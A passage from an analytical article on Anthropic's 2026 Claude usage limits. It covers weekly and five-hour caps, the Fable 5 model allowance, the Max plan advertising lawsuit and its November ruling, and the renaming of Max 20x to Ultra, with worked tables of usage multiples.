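Because of the uncertainty, Vonk kept his regular weekly jobs within the standard limit. He used the extra allowance for work he could postpone, such as a large refactor or an experiment with several agents at once. He also scheduled heavy work for just after his weekly reset, and noticed that he had come to rely on the higher limit for that one morning a week.

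He offers a good explanation for why Anthropic kept extending the offer instead of making it permanent. A company has to honor a permanent limit even on its busiest day and with its most demanding model, but it can end a promotion on a date it chose. Anthropic had just signed the Colossus 1 contract when it permanently doubled the five-hour limit. The short extensions suggest it was checking every few weeks how much extra usage it could support.

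### Faster sessions in Cowork

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion* describes a separate offer that doubled Cowork's five-hour limit from 5 June on the same paid plans. Anthropic later extended this offer too, to 5 August.

For about two months, Claude Code had a permanently doubled session limit and a temporarily higher weekly limit, while Cowork had a temporarily doubled session limit and its usual weekly limit. Cowork users who already used their whole weekly allowance could therefore only use it up faster, as Claude Code users could between 6 and 12 May. The doubled session limit in Cowork helped people with one or two long tasks a week, such as a report that takes an afternoon.

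### Fable and what an allowance buys

The weekly limit also had to cover a more expensive model, Fable 5, which launched on 9 June in a new class above Opus. According to *Claude Fable 5 Free Through June 22*, paid plans included it for two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for it with usage credits. Its API price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Opus 4.8.

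The plan did not last, because the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the model in June. It returned on 1 July with a cap on its use, as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable. Anthropic intended to end this arrangement at the start of 8 July, but after users protested, it extended the arrangement to 12 July a few hours before the deadline, according to Sharma (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*. Anthropic later extended it to 19 July, when it also extended the weekly increase for the first time.

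After that, Max subscribers and people with Premium seats on the Team plan kept access to Fable, still with the cap, while Pro subscribers and people with Standard seats had to pay for it with credits. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) describes the cap as about half of Fable's normal usage limits, which is misleading because Fable has no larger limit of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that the cap is half of the ordinary weekly limit and that Fable draws on the same allowance as the other models. A subscriber who uses half of the week's allowance on Fable therefore has only the other half left for everything else.

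Anthropic adds that Fable uses up the limits faster than other models but does not say how much faster. If usage counts in proportion to the API price, Fable counts twice as much per token as Opus. A task that takes 5 units with Opus would then take 10 with Fable, if both models use the same number of tokens. The table shows how many such tasks fit into a week, assuming that the cap on Fable rises and falls with the weekly limit in Claude Code.

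| Weekly limit in units | Tasks with Opus only | Tasks with Fable up to its cap, then Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (before 13 May) | 20 | Fable not yet released |
| 150 (until 13 September) | 30 | 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 |
| 125 (from 14 September) | 25 | 6.25 + 12.5 = 18.75 |

Someone who moved half of their allowance to Fable in July would have completed only 12.5% more tasks than with Opus in early May, even though the limit was 50% higher. From 14 September they would have completed slightly fewer tasks than in early May, even though the limit was still 25% higher than it was then. The number of tasks doesn't measure the quality of the results, though, and a stronger model may save tokens by getting things right the first time.

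To soften the change for Pro and Standard seats, Anthropic offered each eligible Pro subscriber $100 in credits, equal to the price of five months of the plan. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* offered Team organizations $100 per Standard seat, up to $2,500 in total. At Fable's launch price, $100 buys 10 million new input tokens or 2 million output tokens. Subscribers had to claim the credits by 2 August and could use them on any model until 17 September. Unused credits therefore expired in the same week that Pro subscribers lost part of their weekly allowance.

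### From 150 to 125

On 29 August Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account announced on X that it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%" from 14 September. It added in a follow-up post that this "works out to a 17% reduction in weekly limits" compared with the limits in force that day.

Both percentages are correct. If the original weekly limit was 100 units, the summer limit was 150 and the new one is 125. The rise from 100 to 125 is 25%, and the fall from 150 to 125 is 16.7%. If Anthropic had let the promotion end without raising the original limit, the weekly limit would have fallen by a third.

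With 20 units per session, the number of full sessions in a week went from 5 to 7.5 and then to 6.25. The effect on the hypothetical subscribers from May again depends on how they work:

| Units used per week | Before 6 May | 6–12 May | 13 May–13 September | From 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sessions of 8 units each | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Five sessions up to the cap | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
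| Seven sessions up to the cap | 70 | 100 | 140 | 125 |
| Ten sessions up to the cap | 100 | 100 | 150 | 125 |

Only people who fill more than six sessions a week lost anything when the temporary increase ended in September. The person with five full sessions had received the whole benefit on 6 May, so neither the summer increase nor its end affected them.

The loss probably started at a lower level of use on Max 20x. Based on Dobrushskiy's measurements from the spring, that plan's weekly limit fell from about 5 full sessions to about 4.1. A developer who fills one session every weekday would have barely stayed within the summer limit but would now run out early on the fifth day. On Max 5x, filling five sessions a week uses only about two-thirds of the new limit.

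These figures assume that the basic allowances have not changed since March. Anthropic last gave weekly limits in hours in 2025, when it told Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4. A change of 17% would be hard to notice in a range that wide. Subscribers can still check the direction of the change by comparing their two usage meters. In the example, a full session took 20% of the weekly allowance in early May and 13% in the summer, and takes 16% now.

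Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, published two days after the change, explains that teams that had planned their work around the summer limit have to use less, wait more often or buy more capacity. Better caching can make up for some of the loss. The cache covers only the unchanged beginning of a request, so fixed instructions, tool definitions and project rules should come before anything that changes, such as the time.

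### Was a cut presented as an increase?

Reece, a software developer, wrote that he had to read the announcement several times before he understood that it was "actually bad news". paddo reports that commenters on Hacker News called it "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie". Users on X attached a Community Note, a correction that appears beneath a post when enough users rate it as helpful.

Anthropic disclosed the reduction from the start, so it is wrong to call the announcement a lie. Some articles reported that Anthropic had deleted the thread after the criticism and reposted it with the reduction included. But paddo found the original post still online, with the 17% figure in the next post and the same time on both.

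The objection to the wording is still fair, because nobody's limit went up on 14 September. The 25% increase was relative to a limit that subscribers on eligible plans had last had four months earlier, and that anyone who had joined since mid-May had never had. Anthropic also put the favorable number in the first post, which had 5.4 million views by early September. Many people see only the first post of a thread, and some of the press coverage repeated its framing. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026), published the same day, mentioned only the increase in its title. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* gave both numbers but said Anthropic had "tucked" the reduction into a reply.

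In Anthropic's defense, it had stated in every version of the terms that the weekly limit would return to its standard level. Anyone who took this seriously expected 100 units and got 125. But four extensions had made the end date hard to believe, and on 18 August Anthropic had said that it hoped to keep the whole increase. paddo argues that the real mistake was to keep extending the offer, because after several months people no longer saw it as temporary. paddo also suggests that a clearer announcement would have started with the end of the promotion, then explained that half of the increase would stay and given figures for each plan.

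Anthropic gave no such figures. It promised changes that would "make it feel like you're getting more from Claude", along with better visibility and control of usage. This was an odd way to reassure people who had just learned they would get less, because it didn't commit Anthropic to any particular amount.

### Why Anthropic raised the limit and then lowered it

The strongest evidence points to a shortage of computing power. On 18 August, in Vonk's paraphrase, Anthropic warned that strong demand could make capacity tight in the coming weeks. Eleven days later, it announced that it would keep only half of the increase. Willison reports that Anthropic had also given limited computing power as its original reason for restricting Fable, and that it wanted to gauge demand and capacity before promising subscribers permanent access. The temporary weekly increase let Anthropic gauge demand and capacity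 for Claude Code too.

Anthropic's financial accounts are consistent with this explanation. Between July and September it spent a larger share of its revenue on computing than in the previous quarter, and bought about half of that computing under expensive short-term commitments. It could get more chips that summer, but at a price that made generous subscriptions harder to justify. Notebookcheck reported that Anthropic had called the reduction necessary for the platform's stability, which would support the same explanation, but neither of the two posts mentions stability.

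Competition from OpenAI better explains why Anthropic was so generous in July. On 12 July OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, on the Plus, Business and Pro plans. OpenAI also reset usage limits and promised to make its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, use less of each subscriber's allowance. Willison thought the model was in the same class as Fable and was one reason for Anthropic's extension that day. He thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay on Claude plans, and he urged Anthropic to keep it there permanently. By 20 July Anthropic had agreed to do so, though not for Pro.

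Without the extensions, Anthropic would have withdrawn Fable from subscribers on 12 July and lowered the weekly limit a day later, just as its main competitor was loosening its own limits. This timing probably influenced the decision to extend.

The end of the summer also fits this explanation, but less clearly. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI restored its five-hour limit a few days before Anthropic announced the reduction. Anthropic may have felt safer cutting its limits once its competitor had done so. Or both companies may have run short of chips at the same time, in which case one decision did not cause the other.

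paddo sees all of these changes as pricing. A $200 subscription stays at $200, so Anthropic can change the value of the plan only by changing what it includes. For someone who uses the whole weekly allowance, each unit of work now costs 20% more than in the summer and 20% less than in early May. For someone who never reaches the limit, the price has not changed at all.

One Hacker News commenter, whom paddo cites, paid $800 a month for several Max 20x accounts, or four at $200 each, and estimated that they supplied tokens worth about $12,000 at API prices. If he used them fully, the reduction lowered that value to about $10,000, and he would need a fifth account to do the same work. His estimate may be too high, and API prices include Anthropic's profit, but customers like him give the company a strong reason to adjust the weekly limit carefully.

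There is no direct evidence that Anthropic lowered the limit to earn more, and a shortage of chips would have led to the same decision. How Anthropic treated Fable is a clearer case of pricing. It kept the model for individuals who pay at least $100 a month and offered Pro subscribers a choice between credits and a more expensive plan. A shortage alone could have led it to lower the cap for everyone or to charge everyone credits.

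paddo expects that many professionals will respond to the smaller allowance by doing more of their work in Codex, which they already pay for alongside Claude. Anthropic would not see this in its subscriber numbers, because they would keep both subscriptions.

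## The Max lawsuit and the end of the five-hour limit for top subscribers

On 14 June 2026 Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco over the usage promised in the names of its two Max plans. Anthropic's price page offered "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Max subscribers got 5 or 20 times as much usage as Pro subscribers in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not 5 or 20 times as high.

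Kahn's complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), says he subscribed to Pro in June 2025, then upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026 and Max 20x on 21 April. He says he relied on the advertised multiples for both upgrades, and for the second also on a "Save 50%" label next to the Max 20x price. Within weeks of the second upgrade, he says, he was reaching the weekly limit and had to stop work, ration his use or pay for more.

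Kahn wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan on Claude's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025, which he estimates is thousands of people. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined Kahn in a consolidated complaint. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* dates a class action by a group of users to 8 September. This is probably the consolidated complaint, not another lawsuit.

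### How 20 times and 6 times can both be true

Kahn's figures come from the emails in which Anthropic announced the weekly limits in July 2025. Anthropic estimated that Pro subscribers would get 40–80 hours of Sonnet 4 a week, Max 5x subscribers 140–280, and Max 20x subscribers 240–480, so the Max estimates are 3.5 and 6 times the Pro estimate. Subscribers received only the email for their own plan, so they couldn't make this comparison from it alone.

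Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no estimate for Opus 4. Kahn assumed in Anthropic's favor that Max 5x provided five times as much Opus as Pro, and calculated that Max 20x would then provide six to eight times as much as Pro.

A plan can offer 20 times as much usage per session but only 6 times as much per week if its weekly limit allows fewer full sessions. The table's units are invented, but the ratios between the plans come from the lawsuit.

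| | Pro | Max 5x | Max 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per session | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Multiple of Pro per session | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Units per week | 200 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Multiple of Pro per week | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Full sessions per week | 20 | 14 | 6 |

How much more usage a subscriber gets on Max 20x than on Pro depends on how often they fill a session. Someone who fills three sessions a week can use 600 units on Max 20x and 30 on Pro, which is the full 20 times. Someone who fills 20 sessions a week uses 200 units on Pro, but on Max 20x the weekly limit stops them at 1,200, or six times as much.

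Doubling every plan's session limit on 6 May did not change the ratios between the plans. Sessions still differed by 5 and 20 times, and weeks by 3.5 and 6. But subscribers now reached the weekly limit after fewer sessions, so fewer of them got the advertised multiple over a whole week:

| Sessions filled per week | Max 20x as a multiple of Pro, before 6 May | From 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
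| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |

After the May increase, a developer who filled one session every weekday could use 1,200 units a week instead of 1,000. A Pro subscriber with the same habits gained proportionally more, so the developer's usage fell from 20 times Pro's to 12 times. The increase therefore made the advertising less accurate for some of the subscribers who benefited from it.

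### The age of the figures

The weekly ratios of 3.5 and 6 date from more than nine months before the May increases. Kahn sued five weeks after those increases but used no newer figures, so his calculation describes the plans as they were in the summer of 2025.

Kahn also reports that one full session on Max 20x could use 15% of his weekly limit. He gives no date, but it must have been after he upgraded on 21 April. Dobrushskiy had measured 15.1% on the same plan around the start of March. The session limit doubled on 6 May, so if the basic allowances had not otherwise changed, a full session should have used about 30% of the weekly limit after that date, and 20% after the temporary weekly increase began on 13 May. Kahn's figure therefore most likely comes from his first two weeks on the plan.

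The period covered by the lawsuit is also a problem for the plaintiffs, because it starts in April 2025 and Anthropic did not introduce weekly limits until 28 August. Before then, a subscriber who filled the same number of sessions on Max 20x as on Pro could get 20 times as much usage in a month. The claim is much stronger for the months after that.

### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic argued that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session. It also pointed out that its website disclosed the weekly limits and its right to adjust them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026). The main sales page had an asterisk after "more usage" that led to a note that usage limits applied.

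That note did not mention sessions. Customers had to follow a link to a page of tips on using the limits, then another link to the help page on the Max plan, to find the word. Kahn complains that even the help page did not define a session. He also notes that customers could subscribe without visiting either page.

Anthropic also made arguments that did not depend on what the advertising meant. Kahn relied partly on California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which covers goods and services that people buy for personal use. Anthropic argued that a Max subscription was neither a good nor a service under this law, and that the plaintiffs were not consumers.

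### The ruling of 6 November

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead. In his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, he called the advertising "plausibly misleading". He reasoned that because subscribers pay by the month, they could sensibly expect 5 or 20 times as much usage per month. The explanation of the multiples was "two hyperlinks away" from the sales pages, and he did not think it was enough to end the case.

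The test is whether a significant share of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Courts rarely dismiss a claim on this ground before hearing evidence, and do so only if the advertisement itself makes it impossible to prove that a reasonable customer would be deceived.

*Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Courthouse News account that Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act survived, as did the plaintiffs' claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. According to the same account, Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes.

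This could become a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because many people who reach a weekly limit on a $200 coding plan presumably program for a living. The contract and misrepresentation claims don't depend on personal use, so they may cover many more subscribers.

Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Constantin does not give Tse's reason. Federal courts often dismiss such claims because these laws provide refunds and injunctions, not damages, and a plaintiff who could get damages another way usually has to seek those instead.

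The plaintiffs had also argued that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The peak-hours reduction would be an example, since it took effect partway through most subscribers' billing months. Tse rejected this claim too. Constantin again gives no reason, but Anthropic had reserved the right to change its plans. Anthropic also said in its motion that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to the title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

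This was probably the most important part of Anthropic's partial victory. The company has used the limits all year to match demand to its supply of chips. If it had to keep each subscriber's limits fixed until their next payment, it could not react to a shortage for up to a month, or up to a year for annual subscribers. The remaining claims concern only how it described the plans, and it can change those descriptions without buying more chips.

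At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not settle any facts. Tse did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone, and he did not check the 3.5 or 6 figures. The court also has not decided whether Kahn and Smith may represent other subscribers.

If the case continues, the plaintiffs can demand evidence from Anthropic, including the size of the limits, which it has never published. Any figures it provides might stay confidential. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend the dismissed claims. If they did not, Anthropic had to answer the existing complaint by 16 December.

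### From Max 20x to Ultra

On 30 October, a week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra. Prices and weekly limits stayed the same, but verified Ultra accounts no longer had a five-hour limit.

*Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封* (梦瑶, 2026) summarizes a post in which Mike Overell, who is responsible for Claude subscriptions at Anthropic, explained the new names. The "20x" originally referred to a five-hour session, and it became confusing after Anthropic added a weekly limit that was only 10 times Pro's. Overell apologized for how the company had communicated this.

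His explanation supports Anthropic's claim that the number always referred to a session, but it also supports the plaintiffs' claim that customers could misunderstand the number. The plaintiffs could quote him in an amended complaint. The lawsuit was an obvious reason to change the name, although users had complained about the name before the suit. The change does not affect claims by people who subscribed under the old name.

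The "20x" label compared Ultra's session allowance with Pro's, so it no longer applies to verified Ultra accounts, which have no session limit. The only multiple left for them is the weekly one, which is 10 times Pro's usage. Anthropic also dropped the "5x" label from the cheaper plan, even though the label had become accurate. The company now says that Max provides five times Pro's usage both per session and per week.

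### Verification

Anthropic automatically removed the five-hour limit for most existing Max 20x subscribers on the day of the announcement. New accounts keep a temporary limit until Anthropic has verified them. Verification is automatic and uses the account's history, its payment record and other factors. Anthropic emails the subscriber when it removes the limit. 林 adds that confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not remove the limit by itself. Anthropic does not say how many days verification takes.

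Subscribers can check their status under Settings → Usage. If the "Current session" bar has disappeared, Anthropic has verified the account.

According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), the purpose is to prevent fraud and abuse. The five-hour limit does this fairly well. Someone who opens an account with a stolen card, or resells access to an account, can use only one session's allowance at a time, which gives Anthropic some time to notice. Without the limit, they could use the whole week's allowance in the first few hours.

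### Ten times Pro or six?

Anthropic says Ultra provides 10 times Pro's weekly usage, but the plaintiffs calculated that it provides 6 times. Anthropic left the weekly limits unchanged on 30 October, so this gap remained. The temporary weekly increase and its partial replacement in September can't explain the gap, since they applied equally to Pro and Max.

One possible explanation is that hours are a poor measure of an allowance. Anthropic's 2025 estimates described what "most" subscribers to each plan could expect. People on the $200 plan probably work with larger codebases, so an hour of their work would use more tokens. Ten times the allowance might then last only six times as many hours. If so, the plaintiffs' calculation understates what Max 20x provided from the start.

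Anthropic may also have raised the Max plans' weekly limits relative to Pro's after the summer of 2025. Dobrushskiy found that by early 2026, a week on Max 20x had room for 54% as many full sessions as a week on Max 5x. Anthropic's current weekly multiples of 10 and 5 imply 50%, and the lawsuit's multiples of 6 and 3.5 imply 43%. Dobrushskiy's result is closer to Anthropic's figure, but his Max 20x data covered less than two days, and he did not measure Pro.

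If the current multiples already applied when Kahn bought Max 5x in January 2026, he received the multiple in the plan's name both per session and per week. His second upgrade, to Max 20x, would still have provided only half of what he expected, so the claim about that plan would be the strongest part of the lawsuit.

The choice of multiple also affects the "Save 50%" label. The table shows the price of one Pro-sized allowance on each plan, which is the plan's monthly price divided by its multiple of Pro.

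| Basis of comparison | Pro | Max 5x, now Max | Max 20x, now Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session, as advertised | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Per week, plaintiffs' figures for Sonnet 4 | $20 | $29 | $33 |
| Per week, Anthropic's current figures | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The label was correct when usage was measured by session, because Max 20x cost half as much per unit as Max 5x. By Anthropic's current weekly figures, all three plans offer the same value to someone who uses the full allowance, though Pro is slightly cheaper with annual billing. For $200, Ultra subscribers get a larger allowance in a single account, no session limit, access to Fable, and earlier access to new features.

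### Spending a week's allowance in two days

The end of the session limit lets Ultra subscribers choose when to use their weekly allowance, but it doesn't increase anyone's weekly usage. By Dobrushskiy's measurements, adjusted for the May and September increases, the weekly limit on Max 20x allowed about 4.1 full sessions in October, so each one used about 24% of the week's allowance.

Suppose a developer wants to use the whole weekly allowance in two eight-hour days, starting at 9 a.m. and working at an even pace. They would use 6.25% of it per hour. Under the old rule, they would have run out shortly before 1 p.m. and waited until 2 p.m. for the next session. They would have used 43% of the allowance by 5 p.m. and 86% by the end of the second day. Now they can work without that wait and use all of it.

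The table compares this with other ways of working for a developer who always sends the first message at 9 a.m. and has enough work for several agents at once.

| Working time | Share of the week's allowance, with the five-hour limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour day, as fast as possible | 49% | 100% |
| Two eight-hour days, at an even pace | 86% | 100% |
| Two eight-hour days, as fast as possible | 98% | 100% |

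People willing to work in bursts around the resets could therefore already use almost the whole week's allowance in two days. The change matters much more to someone with only one day before a deadline, who can now do about twice as much in that time. If the weekly reset falls between the two working days, a subscriber can also use one week's allowance on the first day and the next week's on the second.

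Fable still has a separate limit of half the weekly allowance. The developer in the example would reach it at the end of the first day if they used only Fable, and would then have to use another model or pay for usage credits on the second day. Once the whole allowance is gone, they would have to pay or wait, possibly for five days.

This freedom may be expensive for Anthropic even though the weekly total is unchanged. The five-hour limit kept subscribers from using too much at the same time, and the heaviest users can now do that on a weekday morning. Anthropic limits how many people can add to the load this way by restricting the change to one plan and to accounts it trusts.

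### Users' reactions and OpenAI's increase

Early reports describe relief among developers whose work the limit had interrupted, even on the most expensive plan. Responses on X were more mocking. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reports one user's joke that Fable uses up the five-hour limit so quickly that the only solution is to buy the $200 plan. The joke contains a fair criticism, because Pro and Max subscribers still have the limit, and Anthropic removed it for the people who had been least likely to complain about it in the spring.

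OpenAI had made a more generous offer the day before, doubling the allowances for Codex and ChatGPT Work on its Pro and Business Premium plans. 梦瑶 mentions Plus subscribers in one passage and Pro subscribers in another, but 智东西 lists each plan and omits Plus. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement by saying the company had better announce a 28-day reset, apparently making fun of the weekly limit that remained.

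For customers who used their full allowance every week, OpenAI doubled how much they could do, while Anthropic only let them use up their weekly allowance sooner. 梦瑶 found Anthropic's timing awkward for this reason. OpenAI's customers got twice as much as before, but whether they got more than Anthropic's customers depends on the actual size of each company's allowance as well as the percentage increase.

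### The limits in November 2026

Radar Digital reproduces Anthropic's plan table as of 9 November, which lists the same weekly multiples for Max and Ultra as on 30 October. Anthropic's help page *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* lists launch offers for its new Fable model, so the ordinary Fable terms may not have applied to everyone that month.

The table shows the ordinary terms for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team. Multiples are relative to Pro, and prices are for monthly billing on the web. The Fable terms for Pro and Team are as Sood reported them in July. The table leaves out the free plan, which does not include Claude Code, and Enterprise, whose terms depend on the contract.

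| Plan | Price per month | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | Pro's basic allowance | Pro's basic allowance | Usage credits only |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | 5 times Pro | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Ultra, verified | $200 | None | 10 times Pro | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Ultra, not yet verified | $200 | Temporary limit | 10 times Pro | Up to half of the weekly limit |
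| Team, Standard seat | $25 | 1.25 times Pro | Separate limit for each member | Usage credits only |
| Team, Premium seat | $125 | 6.25 times Pro | Separate limit for each member | Up to half of the weekly limit |
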